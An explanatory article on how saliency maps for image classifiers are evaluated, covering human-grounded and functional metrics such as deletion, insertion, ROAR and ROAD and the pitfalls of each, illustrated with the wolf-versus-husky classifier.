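# Evaluating saliency methods: human-grounded and functional metrics, and why one metric is not enough

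## What saliency maps are and the two ways of judging them

A saliency map scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to the model's output. The parts are pixels or small regions in a photograph, words in a text, and points in time in a sensor recording. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the input so that people can see which parts a prediction appears to depend on. A saliency method is the procedure that computes the scores, and researchers have published dozens of these methods.

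Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model, and people who have to act on a prediction use them to decide whether to believe it. Two methods often give different maps for the same prediction, so anyone choosing between them needs a way to judge them. A human-grounded metric is a score based on how people use or judge the maps in a simplified task. A functional metric is calculated from the model, the data and the map, without human participants.

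An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. It labelled one test photograph of a husky in snow as a wolf. Because we know what caused this mistake, the photograph is a useful example for thinking about saliency methods.

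### Seven saliency methods in outline

Write $f_c(I)$ for the classifier's score for class $c$ on image $I$. For the photograph above, $c$ is "wolf".

The plain gradient map comes straight from calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes, and took the largest absolute value over the colour channels $k$:

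$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial f_c(I)}{\partial I_{k,ij}} \right|$$

One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. A pixel of snow scores high if a slight change in its brightness would move the wolf score a lot. The maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns in its chapter on this method and Grad-CAM.

Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), modifies that backward pass. Many units in such a network output zero whenever their input is negative. At each of these units, the method drops the backward signal if the signal is negative or if the unit output zero in the forward pass. The resulting pictures have sharper edges.

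A gradient describes the function only right at the image, and the function can be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, but at $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the only input no credit at all. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline image $I'$, usually black, to the real one:

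$$E_i = (I_i - I'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(I' + \alpha (I - I')\big)}{\partial I_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores now sum to $f_c(I) - f_c(I')$, and in the example $x$ gets the full 1. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $(I_i - I'_i)$ is zero for a black pixel, so a black patch of the husky's coat scores zero however the network uses it, while bright snow has a large factor.

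Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass earlier, usually at the last convolutional layer. There the network holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, adds the grids up by weight and keeps only the positive part:

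$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map had only 14 × 14 cells for two of the networks used, so it shows soft blobs and no fine detail when stretched over a photograph.

The other three methods don't need access to the network's internals. They change the picture, run the classifier again and record how the score changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the image, a technique now called occlusion. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) compared seven saliency methods in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. They turn occlusion into a map by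 giving each pixel the average fall in score over all the squares that covered it.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the moving square with many random masks. Each mask $M_i$ dims a random part of the image and the classifier scores what is left. With $N$ masks, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

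where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. Snow comes out as important if the wolf score tends to be high when the snow is visible.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, first cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It then greys out random subsets of the patches and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the classifier's scores on the altered pictures $z$:

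$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f_c(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ lists which patches are present, $\pi$ gives more weight to pictures close to the original, and $\Omega$ keeps the number of patches in the explanation small. The patches with the largest positive weights form the map, and for the misclassified husky these were patches of snow.

### No true map to compare with

A saliency map can't be checked against a known answer, the way a prediction can when somebody knows that the animal is a husky. Nobody has a list of the pixels that drove a particular output of a trained network, and saliency methods would be unnecessary if somebody did.

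A function can lack a single true saliency map even when we know exactly how it works, so the difficulty isn't only missing data. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, which raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller number, which sets the result. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, averages over every order of switching, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is partly a matter of taste.

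The seven methods above differ in this way. A gradient map measures local slope, an occlusion map measures how much the score drops when a patch is covered, and a RISE map measures the average score while a pixel is visible. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method in this family builds in such choices, so asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

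Evaluation can still rule out some maps, even when it cannot identify one as true. An input that the function does not depend on should score zero, and Integrated Gradients guarantees this. If the animal's colour has no effect on the wolf classifier, a map that puts the weight on the fur is wrong under any of these definitions.

Even ruling out a map is difficult in practice. Suppose a map highlights the snow, and the wolf score falls when a tester paints the snow grey. The classifier may rely on snow, or the score may have fallen because no training picture contained a flat grey area. In the second case, the map may just be highlighting bright pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of mixed up side effects of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the saliency method. They worked instead from axioms, which are properties that a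 method must be proven to have. This avoids the confusion, but the proofs don't show how well a map fits a particular network on a particular photograph, so most of the field continued to use empirical tests.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The map that highlights the snow is accurate because the classifier depends on the snow to tell a wolf from a husky. It looks wrong to people, who would study the animal and ignore the ground.

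Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what drives the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it correctness and notes that "fidelity" is also in use. Plausibility is how well a map matches what a person would consider relevant. The snow map is faithful but implausible. A map centred on the husky's muzzle would do more damage because it would be plausible but unfaithful, giving a user an apparently good reason to trust a classifier that fails on wolves standing on grass.

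Ribeiro and colleagues planted the fault in their example, but Selvaraju and colleagues came across one in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 image-search results for each. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. The rise is consistent with the maps, though balancing the training data might have improved accuracy regardless of what they showed.

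Li and colleagues offer stronger evidence from a case of their own. Their network gave the label "person" to photographs of people with horses or motorbikes, but the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the horse or the motorbike. The network also gave the label "person" to a picture of a motorbike with nobody in it. This error is evidence, independent of any saliency method, that the network used the motorbike to predict "person", as the seemingly mistaken map had indicated.

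Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability. A completely faithful explanation would be the entire network, which nobody can read. LIME penalizes complexity with $\Omega$ for the same reason. But an explanation can be easy to read without being plausible. A few patches of snow are very easy to read, which lets people see that the classifier is bad.

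### From three levels of evaluation to two

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real job with the people who do it, such as doctors diagnosing patients. An explanation succeeds if it improves the result, for example by helping them catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to compare this improvement with how much human-written explanations help on the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence but takes the most work.

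Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, using tasks simple enough for lay participants. In one such task, participants choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

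The husky experiment is at this level. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, two of them mistakes, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Ten trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the same pictures with LIME maps, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same people answered both times, so some of the change may come from a second look, but that alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 12 to 25.

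Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It measures a formally defined property, such as how few features an explanation uses, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when human experiments would be unethical.

The later survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses "functionally grounded" slightly differently from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In the survey, functionally grounded evaluation checks how well an explanation reflects the model, and human-grounded evaluation checks whether people find it useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a functional score needs backing from studies with people before it is strong evidence, whereas the survey treats it as a measure of faithfulness, which is worth knowing for its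 own sake. A claim that one method is "better" because its functional score is higher can mean either thing, and each meaning needs different evidence.

Petsiuk and colleagues take a strong version of the second view. They argue that a classifier may detect cows by the grass they stand on, so a metric that depends on human judgement cannot establish whether a map is correct, and that leaving people out is fairer to the model. This is a good argument about correctness, but it doesn't address whether a correct map helps the person who looks at it.

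Li and colleagues drop the application level and divide metrics into human-grounded and functional ones. They choose functional metrics because participants are costly and hard to standardise, so studies with people do not scale to large datasets. Baer and colleagues report that in 2026 functional evaluation still dominates in machine learning and that user studies remain comparatively rare, partly because of their cost. Functional metrics are less expensive, but their scores may not track what people would gain from the maps.

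The Grad-CAM paper uses both kinds of metric. In the human-grounded test, 43 online workers looked at maps made from photographs containing two kinds of object and said which of the two each map depicted. They were right 61% of the time with a version of Grad-CAM sharpened by Guided Backpropagation and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone, while guessing would give about 50%. In the functional test, Selvaraju and colleagues correlated each map with an occlusion map of the same image, and got 0.261 for the sharpened version and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Both metrics favour the sharpened version, but using the functional metric means assuming that occlusion is the right standard of faithfulness, and even the higher correlation is low.

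### Boxes that people drew

Some metrics compare a map with a region that a person has marked beforehand, typically a box around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues call this a human evaluation metric, while Li and colleagues classify it as computational. Under the definition used here, it is functional because once people have labeled the images, a program can score any number of maps without human participants.

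The boxes still reflect a human opinion about where the evidence should be. A map that highlights the snow in the husky photograph would miss the box around the dog and score zero, although it is faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with a butterfly on a leaf, where their method also marks the leaf, and Petsiuk and colleagues make it with a car on a road. Li and colleagues add that a bad score can mean either that the model does not rely on the object or that the map fails to show that it does. A box metric tests faithfulness only to the extent that the model uses what is in the box. Otherwise it measures plausibility, even though the evaluation involves no participants.

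A metric that involves people can also measure faithfulness. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output and are scored against what it actually outputs, so an attractive map that misleads them about the model lowers their scores. An evaluator therefore has to determine separately, for every metric, whether it involves people and whether it measures faithfulness or plausibility.

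### The order of work

The first evaluation to run depends on the claim being made, since Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that the claim should match the type of evaluation. Much of the remaining choice depends on cost, because it makes little sense to recruit participants for a map that fails a free check.

1. State the claim: that the map reflects the model, that it finds the object, or that it helps a particular group of people do something.
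2. Fix the model, the images and the class to explain, along with the settings of each saliency method. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report choices such as the baseline, because a different baseline can give a different map.
3. Produce the maps, and with them some control maps made without the model, such as random scores or the edges in the picture. They show what a useless explanation would score.
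4. Compute the functional metrics that bear on the claim. To test faithfulness, this usually means deleting or inserting pixels in order of importance and following the class score. Where a known answer exists, compare the map with it.
5. Check that the map changes when the class or the model changes, and that it stays put when the image changes only trivially.
6. Find out whether the metrics themselves give consistent results across images and settings, before reading anything into a small difference between two methods.
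7. If the claim concerns people, run a study with people, on a task as close to the real one as the budget allows.
8. Report the scores separately, with the settings behind them.

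## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

If a saliency map is faithful, changing the pixels it ranks highest should affect the model's output more than changing the pixels it ranks lowest. The most widely used functional metrics test this.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues defined the two best-known versions in the paper that introduced RISE. To compute the deletion score of a map:

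1. Rank the pixels from the highest score in the map to the lowest.
2. Run the classifier on the untouched image and record its probability for the class that the map explains.
3. Overwrite the highest-ranked batch of pixels with a replacement value, such as black, and run the classifier again.
4. Carry on down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

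In the deletion test, a good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. Here the probability should rise early, so a larger area is better.

Let $M^{(k)}$ be a mask that equals 1 on the pixels chosen in the first $k$ steps, and let $I_0$ be the picture that supplies the replacement values. With $K$ steps in all,

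$$I_{\text{del}}^{(k)} = I \odot (1 - M^{(k)}) + I_0 \odot M^{(k)}, \qquad I_{\text{ins}}^{(k)} = I \odot M^{(k)} + I_0 \odot (1 - M^{(k)})$$

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f_c\big(I_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f_c\big(I_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

The area under the curve can be computed by averaging the points or by joining them with straight lines, and the two methods give slightly different numbers for the same run. Li and colleagues also subtract the blank image's score, $f_c(I_0)$, from every point of the insertion curve, so a map's score excludes the probability the model gave the class before any pixels were inserted.

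Both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map with one intense spot and a nearly flat map get the same scores if they rank the pixels the same way, although they would look very different to a user.

The tests require little computation. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing 1,000 at a time takes about 50 runs of the classifier.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the standard classifier ResNet-50. RISE had the best deletion score, 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. It also had the best insertion score, 0.727, with the others between 0.66 and 0.70. But RISE works by masking the image, so it probably has an advantage in tests that also mask it.

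The same experiment shows why we can't compare raw areas across classifiers. With VGG16, a weaker network, all four methods got lower deletion scores, which are better, and lower insertion scores, which are worse. A classifier that is less confident throughout would produce both changes, so they probably don't reflect a difference in the quality of the maps.

### Perturbation curves and the correlation measure

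An older test comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, who extended a procedure for black-and-white images to colour photographs. They measured the area over the curve instead of under it. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write this area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) as

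$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the untouched image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets average over the images in the dataset. In most-relevant-first order, a good map gives a large area because the output drops at once. In least-relevant-first order the tester starts at the bottom of the ranking, where removals should hardly matter, so a good map gives a small area.

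These four scores reduce to two if the tester removes the whole image and uses one replacement value throughout. Most-relevant-first removal then produces the same images as deletion, so its AOPC equals the starting probability minus the deletion score. Least-relevant-first removal produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order. In that case, reporting both deletion and most-relevant-first AOPC provides no more evidence than reporting one of them.

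Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a different measure in 2018 and called it simply "faithfulness". The tester changes one pixel at a time and puts it back before changing the next. Let $R_i$ be the map's score for pixel $i$, and let $\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_i)$ be the drop in output when only pixel $i$ changes. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the two, averaged over images:

$$F = \big\langle \rho(R, \Delta) \big\rangle$$

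This correlation metric takes account of the map's values as well as their order, and each altered image stays very close to the original. But the classifier must run once per pixel. Tomsett and colleagues found that this took too much computation even for images of 32 × 32 pixels, so they estimated the correlation from 100 randomly chosen positions.

In larger photographs, a single pixel rarely matters. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) found that Grad-CAM and related methods all scored near zero on a pixel-level correlation. They attributed this to the coarseness of the maps, and for photographs they deleted square patches instead.

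### When two regions carry the same evidence

For example, an image might have four regions, A, B, C and D. A and B carry the same evidence for the class, such as the snow to the left and right of the husky, while C and D add little. Map P ranks the regions A, B, C, D, and map Q ranks them A, C, D, B. Each cell below gives the regions present and the model's output.

| Map and test | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
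|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, insertion | none .10 | A .75 | AB .82 | ABC .86 | all .90 | .686 |
| Q, insertion | none .10 | A .75 | AC .78 | ACD .88 | all .90 | .682 |
| P, deletion | all .90 | BCD .88 | CD .20 | D .15 | none .10 | .446 |
| Q, deletion | all .90 | BCD .88 | BD .80 | B .70 | none .10 | .676 |

The maps tie on insertion. Both insert A first, which raises the output to .75, and B then adds little whether it comes second or last. P is far better on deletion. Removing A barely changes the output while B is still there, and the output collapses only when both are gone. P removes both within two steps, while Q leaves B until the end.

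Insertion can still detect a map that ranks both copies low. For example, the order D, C, A, B gives an insertion score of only .446. But insertion can't detect a map that ranks one copy high and the other low.

Insertion tests whether the top of the ranking is enough to produce the output, and deletion tests whether the map has found everything that must be removed before the output falls. "The classifier relies on the snow at the left" is true of this image if it means that the snow is enough to produce the output, but false if it means that removing the snow is enough to make the output fall. Some papers combine the tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which gives .240 for P and .006 for Q. The combined score favors P but doesn't show that nearly all of the gap between P and Q comes from deletion.

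The correlation measure does worse here because it never removes two regions together. Removing only A or only B lowers the output by .02, while removing only D lowers it by .04. A map would have to rate D above A to agree with those drops, although A by itself brings the output to .75 and D by itself only to .15.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes another reason the tests favour different maps. Maps that pick out small regions sharply score better on deletion because a good deletion score depends on a fast drop. Spread-out maps score better on insertion because they bring in more secondary information early. As the paper's maps became sharper, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 while the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. But the worked example suggests that a compact map does badly on deletion when the image contains the same evidence more than once and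 the map marks only one copy.

### Pictures unlike anything in training

The main objection to all these tests, as with painting the snow grey, is that the output may fall because the classifier never saw pictures altered this way in training, and not because the tester removed evidence. Li and colleagues warn that the output can change enormously even when the map ranks the removed pixels low.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was therefore still there, and the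 first network failed largely because it had never seen pictures like these.

The problem remains when two maps are compared on the same image. The test removes the same number of pixels for each map at each step, but it may cut out a solid patch for one and thousands of tiny, scattered holes for the other. One of the resulting images may be much less like the images the classifier was trained on.

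Deletion measures what the model outputs when particular pixels turn grey. It is doubtful whether this shows which evidence the model used in the unaltered photograph.

### Choosing the replacement value

The obvious first remedy is a replacement value that makes the altered picture look less strange. None of the common choices is neutral.

Replacing pixels with black creates hard edges, and it can't test regions that are already black, such as a black patch of the husky's coat. Black has the same limitation as a baseline for Integrated Gradients. Samek and colleagues give an example in which a missing stroke is evidence. The gap on the left of a handwritten "3" helps to rule out other digits, but painting it in the background colour changes nothing, so this can't test whether the classifier uses the gap.

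Replacing pixels with the dataset mean leaves a dull, uniform colour with visible edges. Tomsett and colleagues used both the mean and random colours. Random colours remove more information because they destroy a pixel's relation to its neighbours, but they also add noise not found in ordinary photographs.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred background for insertion because pixels added to a plain background can form sharp outlines that mislead the classifier. If the first pixels happen to form an oval, for example, the classifier may see a balloon. For deletion they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the little detail that remains. Its output would then stay high even if the map had picked the right pixels. Because the two scores come from images altered in different ways, the insertion curve is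 no longer a least-relevant-first deletion curve in reverse.

The choice of replacement value changes the scores considerably. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) scored the same maps with three replacement values on a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. The deletion score of Integrated Gradients was 0.156 with black, 0.175 with the mean colour and 0.227 with blur. Grad-CAM's scores were 0.254, 0.280 and 0.323 respectively. Integrated Gradients did better each time, but a reader who compared its blur score in one paper with another method's black score in a second paper could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Schinagl and colleagues average over all three values, which makes a result depend less on one arbitrary choice but doesn't make the altered images any more familiar to the classifier.

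### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues trained new networks on altered images so that the altered test images would resemble the training data. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), starts by computing a saliency map for every training and test image. The tester replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The tester then repeats these steps for the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. If the maps rank the important pixels highest, removing those pixels should make the new network less accurate, so lower accuracy is better.

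Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation are well-known methods, but on three datasets, removing the pixels they ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. An edge detector that ignores the model did at least as well as these three. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute a map for each of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

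The poor result may be partly due to the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed values, which puts pixels with strongly negative gradients at the bottom. When they squared the values first, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues uses absolute values, so the squared result is probably the fairer measure of that method.

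ROAR requires an enormous amount of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, including some for a variant that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs to test eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats. That was too much computation on ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

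ROAR also can't score a single map. It measures the accuracy of a network trained on a whole dataset of altered images, so it assesses a saliency method on average and can't help someone decide whether to trust the map of one X-ray. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study for this reason and because it requires a lot of computation.

A more basic difficulty is that ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that AOPC measures a particular model, while ROAR measures a series of retrained models and so is more a measure of which features of the dataset are important. The wolf classifier relied on snow, but its training pictures also contained animals that a different network could learn to tell apart. If a faithful map marks the snow and the tester removes it from every picture, a retrained network could learn to use the animals instead.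 Its accuracy could stay high, and ROAR would then give the faithful map a bad score.

Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained model is a different model, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the model made no use of those pixels or the same information remains elsewhere in the image. They suggest measuring at several removal levels to detect the second case, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed. That would help with regions A and B above, but less with the wolves, since the original classifier never used the evidence that remains.

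An experiment on a small artificial dataset also supports ROAR. Four of the dataset's 16 features carry information about the label, so the worst possible ranking puts the other 12 first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

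The demonstration is less clear-cut than it looks. By their formula, each data point is

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the label depends only on the sign of $z$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero for the 12 uninformative features. The large noise term $\eta$ enters all 16. A least-squares model therefore gives weight to the uninformative features, because they let it estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. The original model really does depend on them, and the test without retraining was right to register a drop. Retraining lets a new model cancel the noise using the four remaining features. So the example shows that ROAR identifies features that are informative about the label, which is a different property from faithfulness to the model that the map explains.

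### Blurring a map improves its ROAR score

A tester can improve a map's ROAR score by processing the map without looking at the model or the image, so the score does not measure how much the map reveals about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tried a Gaussian blur and a filter that gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. They compared processed and unprocessed maps across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, which gave 81 comparisons for each operation. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the filter in 74.

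Neither operation can add information about the model. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. If $Z$ stands for the model and the method, $A$ for the map, and $\tilde{A}$ for the processed map, then for a given image $X$

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The ROAR score depends on something else, which is how much the altered image still reveals about the label.

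Song and colleagues prove that a saliency map's ROAR score can improve while the map reveals less about the model. Their example is an image of two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, with a label that equals the first pixel. If a map marks the second pixel as more important, ROAR removes that pixel, and a retrained network can still predict the label from the first. If every map is rewritten to rank the first pixel highest, ROAR removes the label information every time, which is a perfect score. But the rewritten map is the same for every model, so it reveals nothing about any of them.

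In real photographs, the effect probably comes from the shape of the holes. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can recover from scattered gaps much more easily than from a missing block. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed random single pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle.

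This casts some doubt on the ranking that Hooker and colleagues obtained. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. The two methods may have found better evidence, or they may have ranked higher partly because they removed larger connected regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. The differences in Hooker and colleagues' results were larger, though. Removing 70% of the pixels by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation left accuracy unchanged, while the better methods lowered it, and smoothness alone may not explain a gap that wide.

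### Corrections that avoid retraining

Rong and colleagues proposed Remove And Debias (ROAD) in 2022 to make the removal of pixels less conspicuous. It replaces each removed pixel with an estimate based on its surroundings, plus a little noise, partly so that the shape of the removed region doesn't reveal the class. If the pixels were filled with grey instead, a map that traces a wolf exactly would leave a wolf-shaped patch, and a classifier might recognise the outline.

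Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use a version of ROAD that runs the original classifier and combines both removal orders:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big( f_c\big(x^{\text{LeRF}}_t\big) - f_c\big(x^{\text{MoRF}}_t\big) \Big)$$

Here $T$ contains the fractions 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. $x^{\text{LeRF}}_t$ is the image with its least relevant fraction $t$ removed, and $x^{\text{MoRF}}_t$ is the image with its most relevant fraction $t$ removed. A higher score is better. This version needs eight runs of the classifier per map and, unlike ROAR, can score a single map.

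ROAD doesn't remove the advantage of blurred maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian blur improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved the ROAR score. Evidently, filling a large hole smoothly doesn't make it easier to recover from.

ROAD also depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues raised a map's values to the power of one eighth, which turns a compact highlight into a broad glow, but the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. They combine ROAD with two measures that respond to the values.

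For text, Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, changed how much of each word the test removes. The two standard metrics for text models resemble deletion and insertion. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted class's probability falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of that probability remains when only those words are kept. Both metrics remove whole words, which leaves broken sentences. Zhao and Aletras instead set to zero a random share of the entries in the vector that represents each word inside the model. A word with importance $a_i$ keeps each entry with probability $a_i$ for sufficiency and $1 - a_i$ for comprehensiveness, where the most important words therefore lose the most entries.

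To test whether this helped, they counted how often each metric scored a real map above a random one for the same text. Over four tasks and five saliency methods, the share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Even the highest share is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from choosing at random. Ties may partly explain the low shares, because the formulas treat any rise in probability as no change, and a tie would count as a failure.

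### How papers use these metrics in 2026

Deletion and related tests are still standard evidence for a new saliency method, usually with some adjustment. In their version of the deletion test, Caicedo and colleagues replace patches of 8 to 32 pixels a side with zeros and integrate the fall in probability, so a higher score is better. Grad-CAM came first of four methods with 0.614, and their own came third with 0.600. They say plainly that their method does not offer superior deletion performance.

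Caicedo and colleagues also acknowledge a bias in their test for tabular data. The test sets each feature to a baseline value and correlates the change in prediction with the map's scores. Integrated Gradients had the highest score on every dataset, tying with the others on one. They note that this is to be expected, because the method explains the difference in prediction between an input and a baseline, which is also what the test measures.

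Schinagl and colleagues take this much further, because they train their maps on the objective that they are scored by. Their method, AHA, is a neural network that takes an image and a class and produces a map. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{del}}\,\text{Del}^{\text{soft}} - \lambda_{\text{ins}}\,\text{Ins}^{\text{soft}}$$

plus a small penalty on isolated bright pixels, with both weights set to 1. The "soft" scores are deletion and insertion with a smooth approximation in place of the ranking step. A true ranking jumps whenever two pixels swap places, which gives the training process no slope to follow. The main results then rank AHA against other methods by deletion and insertion. An optional refinement trains the network for a few more steps on the test image itself, with the same loss. Three steps improved the deletion score from 0.138 to 0.121 and the insertion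 score from 0.611 to 0.649.

There is a reasonable case for optimising these scores directly. Doing so uses no hidden answers, because any saliency method can access the model's output, and RISE queries the model thousands of times per image. If importance is defined as whatever deletion and insertion measure, a map that optimises them is the best possible map. Schinagl and colleagues make a weaker claim, calling the two scores "proxy measures" of explanation quality. Once a method optimises a proxy, a high score is evidence that the optimisation worked, but it becomes much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because exploiting the proxy's errors improves the score just as much. Training on single pixels could lead the network to find patterns that disrupt the classifier for reasons unrelated to the object, so Schinagl and colleagues train on larger regions of varying size.

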